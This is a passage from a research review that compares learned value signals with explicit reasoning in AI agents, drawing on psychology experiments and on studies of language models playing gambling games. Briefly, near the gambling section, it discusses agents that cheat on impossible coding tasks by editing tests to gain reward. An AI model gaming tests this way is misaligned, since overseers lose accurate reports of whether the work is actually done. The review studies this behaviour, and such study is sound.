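Relevance is easy to get wrong. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical products, such as pairs of stockings. They tended to take the one on the right, but they said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that position mattered. Newell and Shanks reply that people probably looked from left to right and preferred each item if it seemed no worse than the one before. On this account, a judgement of quality was the proximal cause, the one operating at the moment of choice, and position mattered only because it set the order of comparison. Likewise, an agent may be unable to report that training penalised tampering with tests, but correctly report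 that it left a test alone because its instructions forbid editing it. In a commentary on the review, the philosopher Louise Antony adds that people had no good reason to prefer one of the identical stockings, so the experiment shows little about how well they report reasons they do have.

Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. They concede that a failure to find awareness is always ambiguous, because the test may have been poor. *Progressing, not regressing* finds that only four of 18 experiments on unconscious processing had awareness measures that met a usual standard of reliability. An unreliable measure labels some aware people as unaware, and their good performance then looks unconscious.

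The replies to Newell and Shanks's review objected to both its criteria and its conclusion. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues argue that asking people questions during a task can push them into a conscious strategy they would not otherwise have used. Newell and Shanks cited a study in which such questions left performance unchanged, but people can reach the same score with different strategies.

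McLaren and colleagues also describe experiments in which people learned by trial and error to sort green squares that differed slightly in brightness or hue. The experimenters then tested them on a much wider range of squares. People who could name the feature that mattered did better as the squares became more extreme. People who could not name it did best on squares slightly beyond the training examples and worse on more extreme ones, as pigeons do. McLaren and colleagues admit that their question about awareness did not meet the sensitivity criterion. Even so, the difference in how people generalised is better evidence of two processes than a failure to name the feature is.

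Another objection is that people may report their knowledge perfectly without having used it to choose, as Maia and McClelland had conceded. Ogilvie and Carruthers, in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, add that someone asked to rate a deck of cards might consult a feeling about it and then give the rating as a judgement. Shanks and Newell (2014) accept in their response, *The primacy of conscious decision making*, that it is hard to show that reported knowledge caused a choice. They define a cause as something without which the behaviour would not have happened, and give the example of people who stop pressing a light switch when told it is disconnected. This is good evidence that the belief matters, but it requires changing the belief, which a report alone cannot do.

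### Removal

If a learned value signal drives safe choices, the agent should stop making them when researchers remove the signal, even if it can still explain what is dangerous. If explicit reasoning drives those choices, the agent should keep making them without the signal but stop when it can no longer use the relevant facts.

Removing a component is most informative when the theories predict different results, as research on learned helplessness shows. Animals that have received shocks they could not control later fail to escape shocks they could. One theory is that they have learned that nothing they do matters. A second is that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and animals with control learn to suppress it. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, explain that both theories predicted the same behaviour in decades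 of experiments. Amat and colleagues then silenced the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, which was thought to carry out this suppression, in rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but in a new task a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second theory had predicted.

A single experiment that removes a value signal can mislead. The removal may also damage general abilities, as it did when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction. If the choice survives, another component may have taken over, or the signal may also lie along directions that the researchers left in place.

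### Changing what an outcome is worth

Outcome devaluation tests whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of the food or out of habit. A hungry rat first learns to press the lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, by feeding the rat until it is full or by pairing the food with an injection that makes it ill. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers food, so the rat cannot learn anything new about pressing. It should now press less if it was pressing for the food, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit.

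According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats usually press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a careful recent version in which mice earned one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test, they drank either that flavour or another for 45 minutes. After limited training, mice pressed less when they had filled up on the earned flavour than on the other, and fullness alone cannot explain that difference.

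Long training does not always produce habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. Schulz and Scheuber report that de Wit and colleagues failed in five attempts to create habits in healthy people by overtraining. They also describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept working for outcomes they had been told were worthless. But the patients knew less about which response earned which outcome. Persistence may therefore reflect missing knowledge instead of habit, so a devaluation test needs to measure that knowledge too.

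Researchers usually describe the contrast as one between model-free learning and model-based planning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and updates it after each outcome:

$$Q_{\mathrm{MF}}(a)\leftarrow Q_{\mathrm{MF}}(a)+\alpha\,\big[r-Q_{\mathrm{MF}}(a)\big]$$

Here $Q_{\mathrm{MF}}(a)$ is the stored value of action $a$, $r$ is the reward just received, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a penalty of −1 every time, a value that starts at zero falls to −0.1, then −0.19, and reaches about −0.88 after 20 penalties. A model-based planner computes the value when it needs it:

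$$Q_{\mathrm{MB}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,V(s)$$

$P(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to outcome $s$, and $V(s)$ is what that outcome is worth now. If the food loses its worth, the planner's value for pressing the lever falls immediately, but the stored value doesn't change until the animal presses again and finds the food unrewarding.

This contrast only roughly matches the one between value signals and explicit reasoning. A planner still has to assign values to outcomes, so a value signal may supply $V(s)$. Planning also need not be explicit, since rats can plan. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent accounts attribute habits to repetition rather than to stored reward.

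### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives one decisive test per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game that tests people on every round. In the standard version, the player first chooses left or right. Left leads to state X 70% of the time and to state Y 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. In each state the player makes another choice, which may give a reward, and the chances of reward drift slowly.

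The informative rounds are those in which a rare transition ends in a reward. Suppose all values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. The player goes left, unexpectedly lands in Y and wins 1 point. A model-free learner that credits the first choice with the reward raises the value of left to 0.6 and leaves right at 0.5, so it tends to go left again. A planner raises the value of Y to 0.6 and calculates that left is worth $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.6=0.53$ and right is worth $0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.6=0.57$. It should switch to right, which is more likely to lead to Y.

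People use both planning and values learned from past rewards. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports an average weight on planning of 0.63 in people with alcohol use disorder, where 1 would be pure planning. Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both planning-based and model-free predictions, in about the proportions that best explained each person's choices. They had expected a purely model-free prediction error there. So even in people, finding a value signal does not show that past rewards alone produced it.

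*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that the language model GPT-3 made choices on the task that fit model-based planning. However, the task was already well known, so GPT-3's training data may have included descriptions of it.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports a cleaner case, because the network had never been trained on text. After a model-free algorithm trained it on many versions of the game, the network's choices showed a fully model-based pattern, so reward training can produce behaviour that looks like planning. But the network may instead have learned a fixed rule, such as "after a reward in Y, go right", and made the same choices without working out their consequences.

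Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found that a model-free formula described Llama 3 70B's choices better than simple repetition did. This does not contradict the GPT-3 result. In their version of the task, each first choice led to the same state every time, so there were no rare transitions to distinguish model-free from model-based control.

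No one seems to have published a standard devaluation test on a language-model agent. Schulz and Scheuber design one but don't run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length. They would then either set the reward to zero without saying so or tell the agent that the outcome is worthless, and test both copies without feedback.

Two related experiments suggest what to expect. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines whether reward training makes small language models keep using a familiar tool, such as a key, after it stops working. Whether they do depends on how often they already succeed with the right alternative, because training cannot reward an action that a model never tries. In *CHART* (2026), reward training taught a model to run several searches at once. It did so on 91% of turns with the instructions and software used in training, on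 45% with other setups that still included a request for parallel searches, and on 2% with setups that did not. The fall to 2% may simply reflect the missing request, but the fall to 45% is more informative because the reason for searching in parallel had not changed.

### An agent told that a folder has become disposable

Suppose training penalised an agent 20 times for deleting files in a folder called "archive" and never for deleting files in one called "scratch". Its stored values are about −0.88 for clearing archive and 0 for clearing scratch. A user now writes that archive is disposable and that scratch holds the only copy of the company's accounts, and asks the agent to clear one of them to free space.

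An agent that follows its stored values will spare archive and delete the accounts. An agent that reasons from the message will clear archive. Real agents may combine the two, with a weight $w$ on planning:

$$Q(a)=w\,Q_{\mathrm{MB}}(a)+(1-w)\,Q_{\mathrm{MF}}(a)$$

If planning assigns 0 to clearing archive and −1 to clearing scratch, the combined values are $-0.88(1-w)$ and $-w$. The agent correctly clears archive once $w$ exceeds about 0.47, but at $w=0.6$ the margin is still narrow (−0.35 against −0.60). Researchers should therefore measure how likely each choice is, because an agent can choose correctly even when its learned values strongly favor the wrong choice.

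The agent might also refuse to touch either folder. It may have learned to avoid deletion in general, or it may reason that deletion is permanent and the user could be mistaken. Researchers could compare it with an otherwise identical copy that never received the penalties. If that copy hesitates over archive just as much, the penalties are not the reason. Researchers should also ask the agent which folder is vital, in case it misread the message.

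Schulz and Scheuber propose a further control called a told copy, which also hasn't had the training but reads a description of it in its prompt. If the told copy avoids archive as the trained model does, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading about the penalties. If it doesn't, and it can use such descriptions in other tasks, then training added something that the description did not.

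### Value signals that change with the prompt

The worked example assumes that the user's message does not change the stored value, which is true of some artificial agents. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a team of simulated agents chose actions with a fixed value network that had no access to the operator's instructions. The success rate was 0.85 and the collision rate was 0.22 under each of ten different instructions about speed, safety and coordination.

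A language model computes its activations from the whole prompt, so a user who calls the archive disposable might change the signal that marks deletion as bad, even though the weights stay the same. Demircan and colleagues found an internal feature in Llama that roughly tracked the prediction errors of a model-free learner. The feature jumped when the rewards described in the prompt changed, and Llama played significantly worse when they switched it off. *The Value Axis* (2026) likewise constructs a value direction from conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule and a user scores each guess +1 or −1. Words can change value signals in people too. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people who were only told that a face predicted a shock sweated as much when they saw the face as people who had been shocked.

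If the agent clears archive, it may have reasoned about the message, or the message may have changed its value signal directly. Continued avoidance is easier to interpret. If the agent can say that archive is disposable and has no reason to doubt the user, but still avoids archive, it is probably responding to something it learned in training.

One remedy is to avoid words such as "disposable" and "vital" and make the agent infer which folder matters. For example, the user could write that last night's backup copied everything in archive and skipped scratch. The signal should then change only if it depends on that inference, not just on the wording.

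A stronger remedy is to record the value signal without the message, then restore it while the agent reads the message. If the agent avoids archive again while still able to say that the folder is disposable, the choice follows the signal, but if it clears archive anyway, that signal does not drive the choice. This test is convincing only if the signal does not also carry facts about the folders.

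### Why a double dissociation is stronger

In a double dissociation, removing one component impairs task A but spares task B, and removing a different component does the opposite. Either result alone might just mean that one task is harder. Suppose both tasks depend on one general ability, and A needs 80% of it while B needs 50%. Damage that leaves 60% will impair A and spare B, but no amount of damage can impair B and spare A. Finding both patterns therefore rules out the simplest explanation, that one shared process has become weaker.

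Research on animals comes close to separating a value signal from explicit reasoning. Disrupting the prefrontal cortex makes rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that their actions remain sensitive to devaluation after disruption of the dorsolateral striatum. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), removing one network from an artificial agent shifted its choices on the two-step task away from the model-based pattern. Completing the separation in the agent would also require a removal that weakened model-free choice and left planning intact.

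The human evidence on the gambling task is less complete. It includes patients who knew which decks were bad but still chose them, but it also needs people who choose well without knowing which decks are bad. People with amnesia are the obvious candidates, but the results conflict, as Fernie and Tunney explain. Gutbrod and colleagues found that amnesic patients did not learn to choose well, but their procedure delayed the feedback after each choice. Turnbull and Evans found that such patients can learn the game when there are no long delays.

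For an AI agent, researchers would need to test two kinds of safe choice under two interventions. The first kind might be refusing a request much like those the agent was penalised for fulfilling in training, and the second might be avoiding an action that is dangerous only because of a new fact in the prompt. If value signals drive the familiar refusals and reasoning drives the new choices, removing the value signal should impair only the first kind, and preventing the agent from using the new fact should impair only the second. This result would be strong evidence for two separable processes, but researchers would still have to establish what each one does. Shanks and Newell warn that dissociations are hard to interpret.

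| Test | Prediction if a value signal drives the choice | Prediction if explicit reasoning drives it | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The signal predicts the choice before any relevant reasoning | The choice stays open until the reasoning reaches the relevant facts | Early facts can predict what later reasoning will conclude; the measurement may create or shift the signal |
| Report | The agent may be unable to give the real basis of its choice | The agent can state the facts it used | Poor questions miss knowledge; accurate knowledge may play no part in the choice; asking may change the strategy |
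| Removal | Safe choices fail without the signal, though the agent still knows the facts | Safe choices survive loss of the signal but fail when the agent cannot use the facts | General damage; backup processes; a removed direction may carry both value and fact |
| Changed worth | The old choice persists after the outcome changes | The choice changes at once, without new feedback | The agent may misread or distrust the message; the message may change the value signal too |
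| Double dissociation | Removing the signal impairs familiar safe choices and spares those that depend on a new fact | Blocking the new fact impairs the choices that depend on it and spares familiar ones | The tasks may differ in other ways; two separate processes need not be a value signal and reasoning |

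## Language models given gambling tasks

Several research groups have had language models play the Iowa Gambling Task or similar games. A model that plays well has used past outcomes to avoid options that lose overall, which Damasio argued people do with the help of somatic markers. But a model has no body, its parameters stay fixed during the game, and its past results are available in its prompt.

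### Near-optimal play

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people recruited at Chinese universities. The study replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs to make the task harder to recognise. Players started each 80-round game with a loan of 2,000 points and a hint that some chests were worse than others. Before each choice, the prompt listed the model's earlier choices and what each had won or lost. The model then wrote its reasons and named a chest.

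All five models outscored the people, and four scored close to two standard algorithms for this kind of problem. The table gives choices in the last ten rounds to the nearest percent. As in the original game, C and D are the good decks, and C's penalties are more frequent but smaller than D's.

| Player | Deck C | Deck D | Good decks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 71% |
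| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 97% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 97% |

Li and colleagues infer that the models are more sensitive than people to how often penalties occur. But three models favoured D and two favoured C, so the models don't all avoid frequent losses. The two decks pay the same in the long run, so a player who has found both loses nothing by staying with one.

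The claim about non-human learning rests on an equation that Li and colleagues fitted to the choices:

$$E_j(t)=A\,E_j(t-1)+\delta_j(t)\,u(t)$$

Here $E_j(t)$ is the value of deck $j$ after round $t$, $A$ is the share of the old value that survives each round, and $\delta_j(t)$ is 1 if the player chose deck $j$ and 0 otherwise. The last term, $u(t)$, is how much the round's result counts. A gain of $m$ points counts as $m^{\alpha}$ and a loss of $m$ points as $-\lambda m^{\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ controls how much the size of a result matters and $\lambda$ gives losses extra weight.

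The average $A$ was 0.71 for people and between 0.86 and 0.99 for the models. At the human rate, about 3% of a result's influence remains after ten rounds, compared with about 80% at DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.98. The average $\alpha$ was 0.32 for people and at least 0.82 for every model. With $\alpha=0.32$, a loss ten times as large counts only about twice as much. This would help explain why people like the original deck B, which has a single huge loss. For GPT-4o, a loss ten times as large counts about nine times as much.

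Much of this difference could come from the set-up. People saw only the latest result and their running total and had to remember the rest, while the models had a complete list of results. The equation also describes choices without showing how the player made them. A model that added up each chest's results and chose the best chest would probably show an $A$ near 1 too, even if it had no value signal of the kind the equation suggests.

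*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite about memory, because people carried past results forward better than the language models did. The study compared 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with three models, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview. Each model played 48 games with ordinary instructions and 48 with a request to reason step by step. Random three-letter strings replaced the deck letters, and the payoffs rotated among them. The equation that fitted best, called value plus sequential exploration, combines a deck's value from past results with a separate value for exploring it. The fitted equation also showed that the models responded more accurately than most people to the size of wins and losses, and chose more consistently.

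Zhang and colleagues suggest that somatic markers might give people this advantage. But a fitted decay rate doesn't measure feeling, and Li and colleagues found that the models had the advantage instead. The two experiments used different models, payoffs, equations and prompts, any of which could reverse the result.

DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more than the students as a whole and about as much as the 48 students who won the most. However, the comparison leaves out the worst play. Zhang and colleagues excluded the games that both GLM models played with ordinary instructions because the models kept repeating choices without adapting. The exclusions are also modest evidence that reasoning matters, since these models adapted only when the prompt asked them to reason.

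### A game that models play badly

Good play on the Iowa Gambling Task doesn't carry over to every gambling task. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 dollars to play a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. Each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, so the best strategy was to stop at once. With every bet fixed at 10 dollars, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from 5 to 100 dollars, the rate rose to between 5% and 72%, depending on the model.

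A larger maximum bet explains only part of the harm from letting models choose their bets freely. In one test with a $70 betting limit, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose a stake once and kept it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of stake after a loss, though some of the gap arises because fixed stakes also made the model less likely to start betting. Telling models to maximise expected value reduced the harm in every model that showed it, so they could evidently follow the right rule better than they did by default.

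### Anger before the game

If value signals guide a model's choices, an induced emotion might disturb them. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked each model to imagine a scene that would make it angry and describe it in about 100 words without naming the emotion. They put this text into the conversation as the model's answer to "How are you feeling right now?" The model then played 100 rounds of the Iowa game with the usual wins of 100 and 50 dollars.

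The study used four open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) in three agent designs. The Query agent received a list of past outcomes, ReAct wrote a short line of reasoning before each choice, and Reflexion kept a brief written strategy that it revised as it played. Each pairing of model and design played with 18 random seeds in each emotional condition, with the order of the decks shuffled.

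Even without anger, these models played far from optimally. Over the first 40 rounds, their average number of good cards minus bad cards ranged from −5.0 to 9.2, where random play would average zero. Qwen2.5-7B in the ReAct design scored zero every time and ended with exactly its starting money, as it would if it drew ten cards from each deck. Reflexion agents came closest to the human learning curve.

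Anger had no reliable average effect. Ho and colleagues made 48 comparisons between angry and neutral play in the first 40 rounds, and two were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. This doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because for the Reflexion agents the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about three or four choices in a block of 20.

They then looked for effects that depended on how the game had started. When GPT-OSS-20B with Reflexion had chosen badly in the first 20 rounds, it corrected itself less in the next 20 if it was angry. To examine this, Ho and colleagues fitted the probability of choosing deck $d$:

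$$P(d)\propto \exp\!\left(\beta\,\mu_d+\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{n_d+1}}\right)$$

$\mu_d$ is the average result from the deck so far, and $n_d$ is the number of cards taken from it. A larger $\beta$ means that past results influence the choice more, and a larger $\gamma$ means that the player is more drawn to decks it has rarely tried. This agent's $\beta$ was lower under anger in rounds 21 to 30.

The angry agents' lower $\beta$ means they responded less to both wins and losses, because $\mu_d$ combines the two. Ho and colleagues describe these agents as less sensitive to penalties. The failure to correct a bad start was significant in only one model, and the researchers looked for it after finding no general effect, so it needs a new test. Other effects of anger were inconsistent. Anger made the Query agent settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier with Qwen2.5-7B, but later with GPT-OSS-20B.

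The procedure also may not have induced anything like an emotion. Three human readers identified the intended emotion in 95% of a sample of scenes, so the text did convey it, but the model could still treat an angry story as irrelevant to a game about treasure chests. The lack of an average effect is weak evidence against value signals, because the scenes may never have changed any signal involved in choosing.

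### A factual label and an emotion signal

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, directly changed the activations of Gemma 3 1B, a model with one billion parameters. Glover was trying to reproduce the difference between healthy players and Damasio's patients, who could know which decks were bad and still choose them.

Glover used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. At layer 22, 310 features were active on texts about emotions such as grief, fear and joy, but almost inactive on neutral texts. To build a signal for a particular experience, Glover ran a description of it through the model and compared its features with the average over several experiences. The 50 features that differed most, each weighted by its strength, then formed a vector $\Delta r$. Glover calls this vector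 an echo and adds it back at every token while the model answers:

$$r'_t=r_t+\alpha\,\frac{\lVert\bar r\rVert}{\lVert\Delta r\rVert}\,\Delta r$$

Here $r_t$ is the original activation at token $t$, $\lVert\bar r\rVert$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha=0.20$, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. The full design triggers the signal when the current situation matches a stored one, as measured at layer 7.

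The decision task was much simpler than the Iowa game. The model chose once between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. In the label condition, the prompt stated these facts. Glover knew that the model tended to choose blue and whichever path came first, so it had to go against at least one of these habits to choose red.

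Each condition had 40 valid answers, 20 for each order of the paths. Glover gives the overall rates and three of the rates with blue first, and the rates with red first follow from these:

| Condition | Good choices | Blue path first | Red path first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Emotion signal only | 22% | not given | not given |
| Factual label only | 52% | 10% | 95% |
| Label and signal | 80% | 70% | 90% |

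The signal alone made almost no difference, but adding it to the label significantly raised good choices, from 52% to 80%. Glover concludes that the signal amplifies knowledge but can't replace it. If so, this small model needed both a fact and a value signal to choose well.

The order of the paths complicates this conclusion. With the label alone, the model took the first path in 37 of 40 trials. The label was enough for the model to choose red when red came first, but rarely when blue had the advantage of both colour and position. All the benefit of the signal came from trials with blue first. The signal may have made the facts more influential, or it may only have disrupted the model's habit of taking the first option, so that the label determined its choice.

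A random vector of the same length could distinguish these possibilities, but none of the four conditions included one. If a random vector plus the label also produced 80% good choices, the emotional content would be irrelevant. Glover's formula selects from all 16,384 features, so the signal may contain facts about the bad path as well as emotional content.

The strength of the signal is another concern. In a preliminary sweep, the signal had no effect below $\alpha=0.15$, and good choices jumped from 15% to 67% at 0.20, the strength Glover then used. At that strength, about half of the model's responses turned into unrelated stories. Results based on the valid answers could be misleading if the signal made valid answers more likely for some choices than for others.

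The signal also differs from a somatic marker, which is tied to one option. Glover added the same vector at every token, whichever path the model was describing. The signal alone did not indicate which path to avoid, so it is unsurprising that it was useless without the label.

The signal did have an effect of its own in a different task, where it was applied at a quarter of the strength. Given stored experiences of danger in a warehouse district and safety in a market, the model continued stories set in places that resembled one or the other. Another model, which wasn't told the condition, rated how threatening each continuation was. The ratings rose more steeply with similarity to the dangerous place when Glover added the signal (a slope of 0.80 against 0.56). The label alone produced a steeper slope still, 1.20, and adding the signal didn't increase it further. A signal can therefore change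 how a model describes a situation without changing what it chooses.

Glover's main result comes from one very small model making one binary choice. It usefully shows how to vary a fact and a signal independently, but it is weak evidence about how larger agents choose. Other researchers have since steered or studied emotion vectors in larger models, with tests closer to real misconduct.

### Attitudes to risk and reported feelings

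A stable tendency to take or avoid risks might also reflect a learned value signal. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 100 people on flying a drone through drifting winds, assigning patients to levels of urgency, and dividing money among investments. Players rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories from cautious to aggressive. They then fitted a curve for each player and task that predicts the decision from the rated danger, and used the curve's average height to measure the player's attitude to risk. This lets them distinguish a player who underestimates danger from one who sees it and accepts it.

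Five of the six models kept nearly the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone rankings correlated only weakly with the others (0.33, not significant for six models), so the claim that the order is stable depends on treating Grok 4 as an exception. Rising danger also changed decisions more sharply in some tasks than in others.

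The drone task does not fully separate belief from action, because players rated the danger after the flight and their own manoeuvres could have influenced the rating. Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people, but six models would probably cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same distribution.

A consistent attitude to risk could come from a value signal that makes risky options less attractive. It could equally come from a rule that a model could write out and apply in each trial, such as "when unsure, assume the patient is seriously ill". To find out which, researchers would have to change the rule or the signal and see whether the attitude changes.

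In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine trained chat models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The models then chose between sure amounts and gambles over the same range. Each model took part as 30 simulated participants.

When the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, they often rated even small sums strongly, and larger sums only slightly more so. Most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. People had rated gains and losses about equally intensely in the study on which Marks and Vollberg based the task. Two of the models also rated all the amounts together in one prompt, and those ratings were almost proportional to the amounts.

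The imbalance between gains and losses largely disappeared when the models chose gambles. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower.

Marks and Vollberg also tested whether a model's own ratings explained its choices better than the money did. Across two models, the ratings did better only for Kimi K2.5, when its earlier ratings were in the prompt. Even then, the ratings did no better than an account that gave each simulated participant its own preferences about money. The ratings' advantage over the money was also not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with stock trades.

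This mismatch between ratings and choices is evidence against using a model's reported feelings to measure what drives its choices, but it is weaker evidence about internal value signals. A model could learn from human writing that wins feel wonderful, repeat that when asked, and use a different internal signal to choose. Marks and Vollberg also point out that choosing always involves comparing, and that comparing made the ratings more even too, so the mismatch doesn't prove that ratings and choices have separate sources.

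### A task known from training data

The Iowa Gambling Task is famous, so a model may have read that players should avoid the decks with large wins. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) argues more generally that models may recognise an experiment and adapt their answers. It contrasts this with studies of people, in which researchers usually conceal the exact purpose.

Telling a model which experiment it is in can greatly change its answers. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group of actors unanimously gives a wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. GPT-OSS-120B never went along with the group when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt said that this was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed 83.3% of the time, often after stating the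 right answer. When invented strings of symbols replaced the lines, it conformed 39.2% of the time if the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly conformed whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

The same model can therefore have the relevant knowledge but act differently depending on how it interprets the situation. Naming the experiment may have led GPT-OSS-120B to recall the published result, or the word "conformity" may have worked as an instruction. Bose didn't test the Iowa game, so the size of this problem there is unknown.

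Shuffling or renaming the decks only partly protects against memorization. A model that has memorized the original payoffs can tell whether a deck is bad from its first card, because only the bad decks pay 100 dollars. Li and colleagues changed the payoffs, which is better, but they kept the four options, the loan of 2,000, the hint about bad options and the rule that worse decks have higher wins.

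Two findings suggest that recall isn't the whole explanation. Li and colleagues' models chose better as the game went on, whereas a model that already knew the answer should have chosen well almost from the start. Ho and colleagues' smaller models often played poorly even with the original payoffs. A stronger test would cross Bose's two changes, naming the Iowa task in only some prompts and making the high-winning decks the good ones in half of the games. A model that relies on the textbook answer would choose the wrong decks in that half.

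### From good bets to safe choices

Even with an unfamiliar game, the list of past results would make good play hard to interpret. Suppose the list shows that chest 1 has paid 100, 100 and −350, and that chest 3 has paid 50, 50 and 25. A model can calculate that chest 1 has lost 150 in total and chest 3 has gained 125. It could also form an internal value for each chest while reading, as Demircan and colleagues found in Llama. Both methods favor chest 3, and the reasons the model writes before choosing don't establish which method it used.

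The changed-worth test would be more informative here than another comparison of scores. The experimenter could tell the model halfway through the game that the contents of chests 1 and 3 have been swapped. If the model can report the swap but keeps choosing chest 3, the old results still influence its choices despite the new information. An immediate switch would be harder to interpret, as in the archive folder example.

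Winning points is also a different goal from acting safely. No rule forbids the bad decks, they harm only the player, and the player has to try them to learn that they are bad. An agent often has to choose safely the first time, without a list of earlier losses to learn from, because trying a harmful action, such as deleting a company's records, already does the damage.

Following rewards can even conflict with acting safely. In the impossible coding tasks of Zhong and colleagues, an agent can pass the tests only by cheating. An agent that learned from its past scores that editing a test scores higher than reporting the problem would be doing what the Iowa game rewards. Its skill at following rewards would make it less safe unless something else, such as a learned aversion to tampering or a rule it reasons from, counted against the extra points.

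## What models say guides them, compared with what they do

Researchers can ask a model to describe its own habits, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, and compare both with what it does. This doesn't require access to the model's activations, so it works for commercial models as well as open ones. The main difficulty, as in the gambling research, is that a model can give a correct account that played no part in its choice, or leave out the real cause because nobody asked the right question.

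### Asking a model about its habits

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples of risky choices that were never described as risky. They then asked the models about themselves to test whether they could identify this tendency. The paper concludes in its subtitle that language models "are aware of their learned behaviors". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later examined how little it takes to produce this awareness.

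A disposition learned purely from examples is a good candidate for a value signal. If models can describe such dispositions, the report test is weaker, because an agent could accurately explain its own caution without having reasoned its way to cautious choices. Its explanation would then be no evidence of such reasoning.

The self-description could arise in several ways. Training might strengthen a general representation of boldness that affects both the gambles a model takes and how it describes itself. The description would then be accurate but would not affect the model's choices. Or the model might predict that it would accept an imagined gamble and describe itself accordingly. The description helps cause a choice only if the model uses it when choosing ("I take risks, so I'll take this one"). Researchers could test for this by training a bold model to call itself cautious, without using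 gambles in the new training, and checking whether it then gambles less. Even if it did, the new training might have weakened the boldness directly.

*Looking Inward* (2024) suggests that self-reports can draw on something inside the model. Researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, so they had some information that the data did not supply. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

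However, a model can predict its own answer by working it out. If asked whether its answer to a sum would be even, it can do the sum internally and check. This gives it a better way to predict its behavior than an outsider has, but no special insight into the reasons for that behavior. A coding agent could correctly predict that it would leave a test unchanged and still be wrong about why.

Models' reports about their feelings seem less reliable than their predictions of their own behaviour. In Marks and Vollberg's experiments, models' ratings of how they felt about wins and losses predicted their gambles poorly. This doesn't conflict with the results in *Looking Inward*, because the models in that paper were trained to predict their own behaviour, while Marks and Vollberg's models had no special training in rating their feelings.

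### Reasons missing from written reasoning

Written reasoning has one advantage over a later interview. The model writes it before answering and can use it to reach the answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually test this by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

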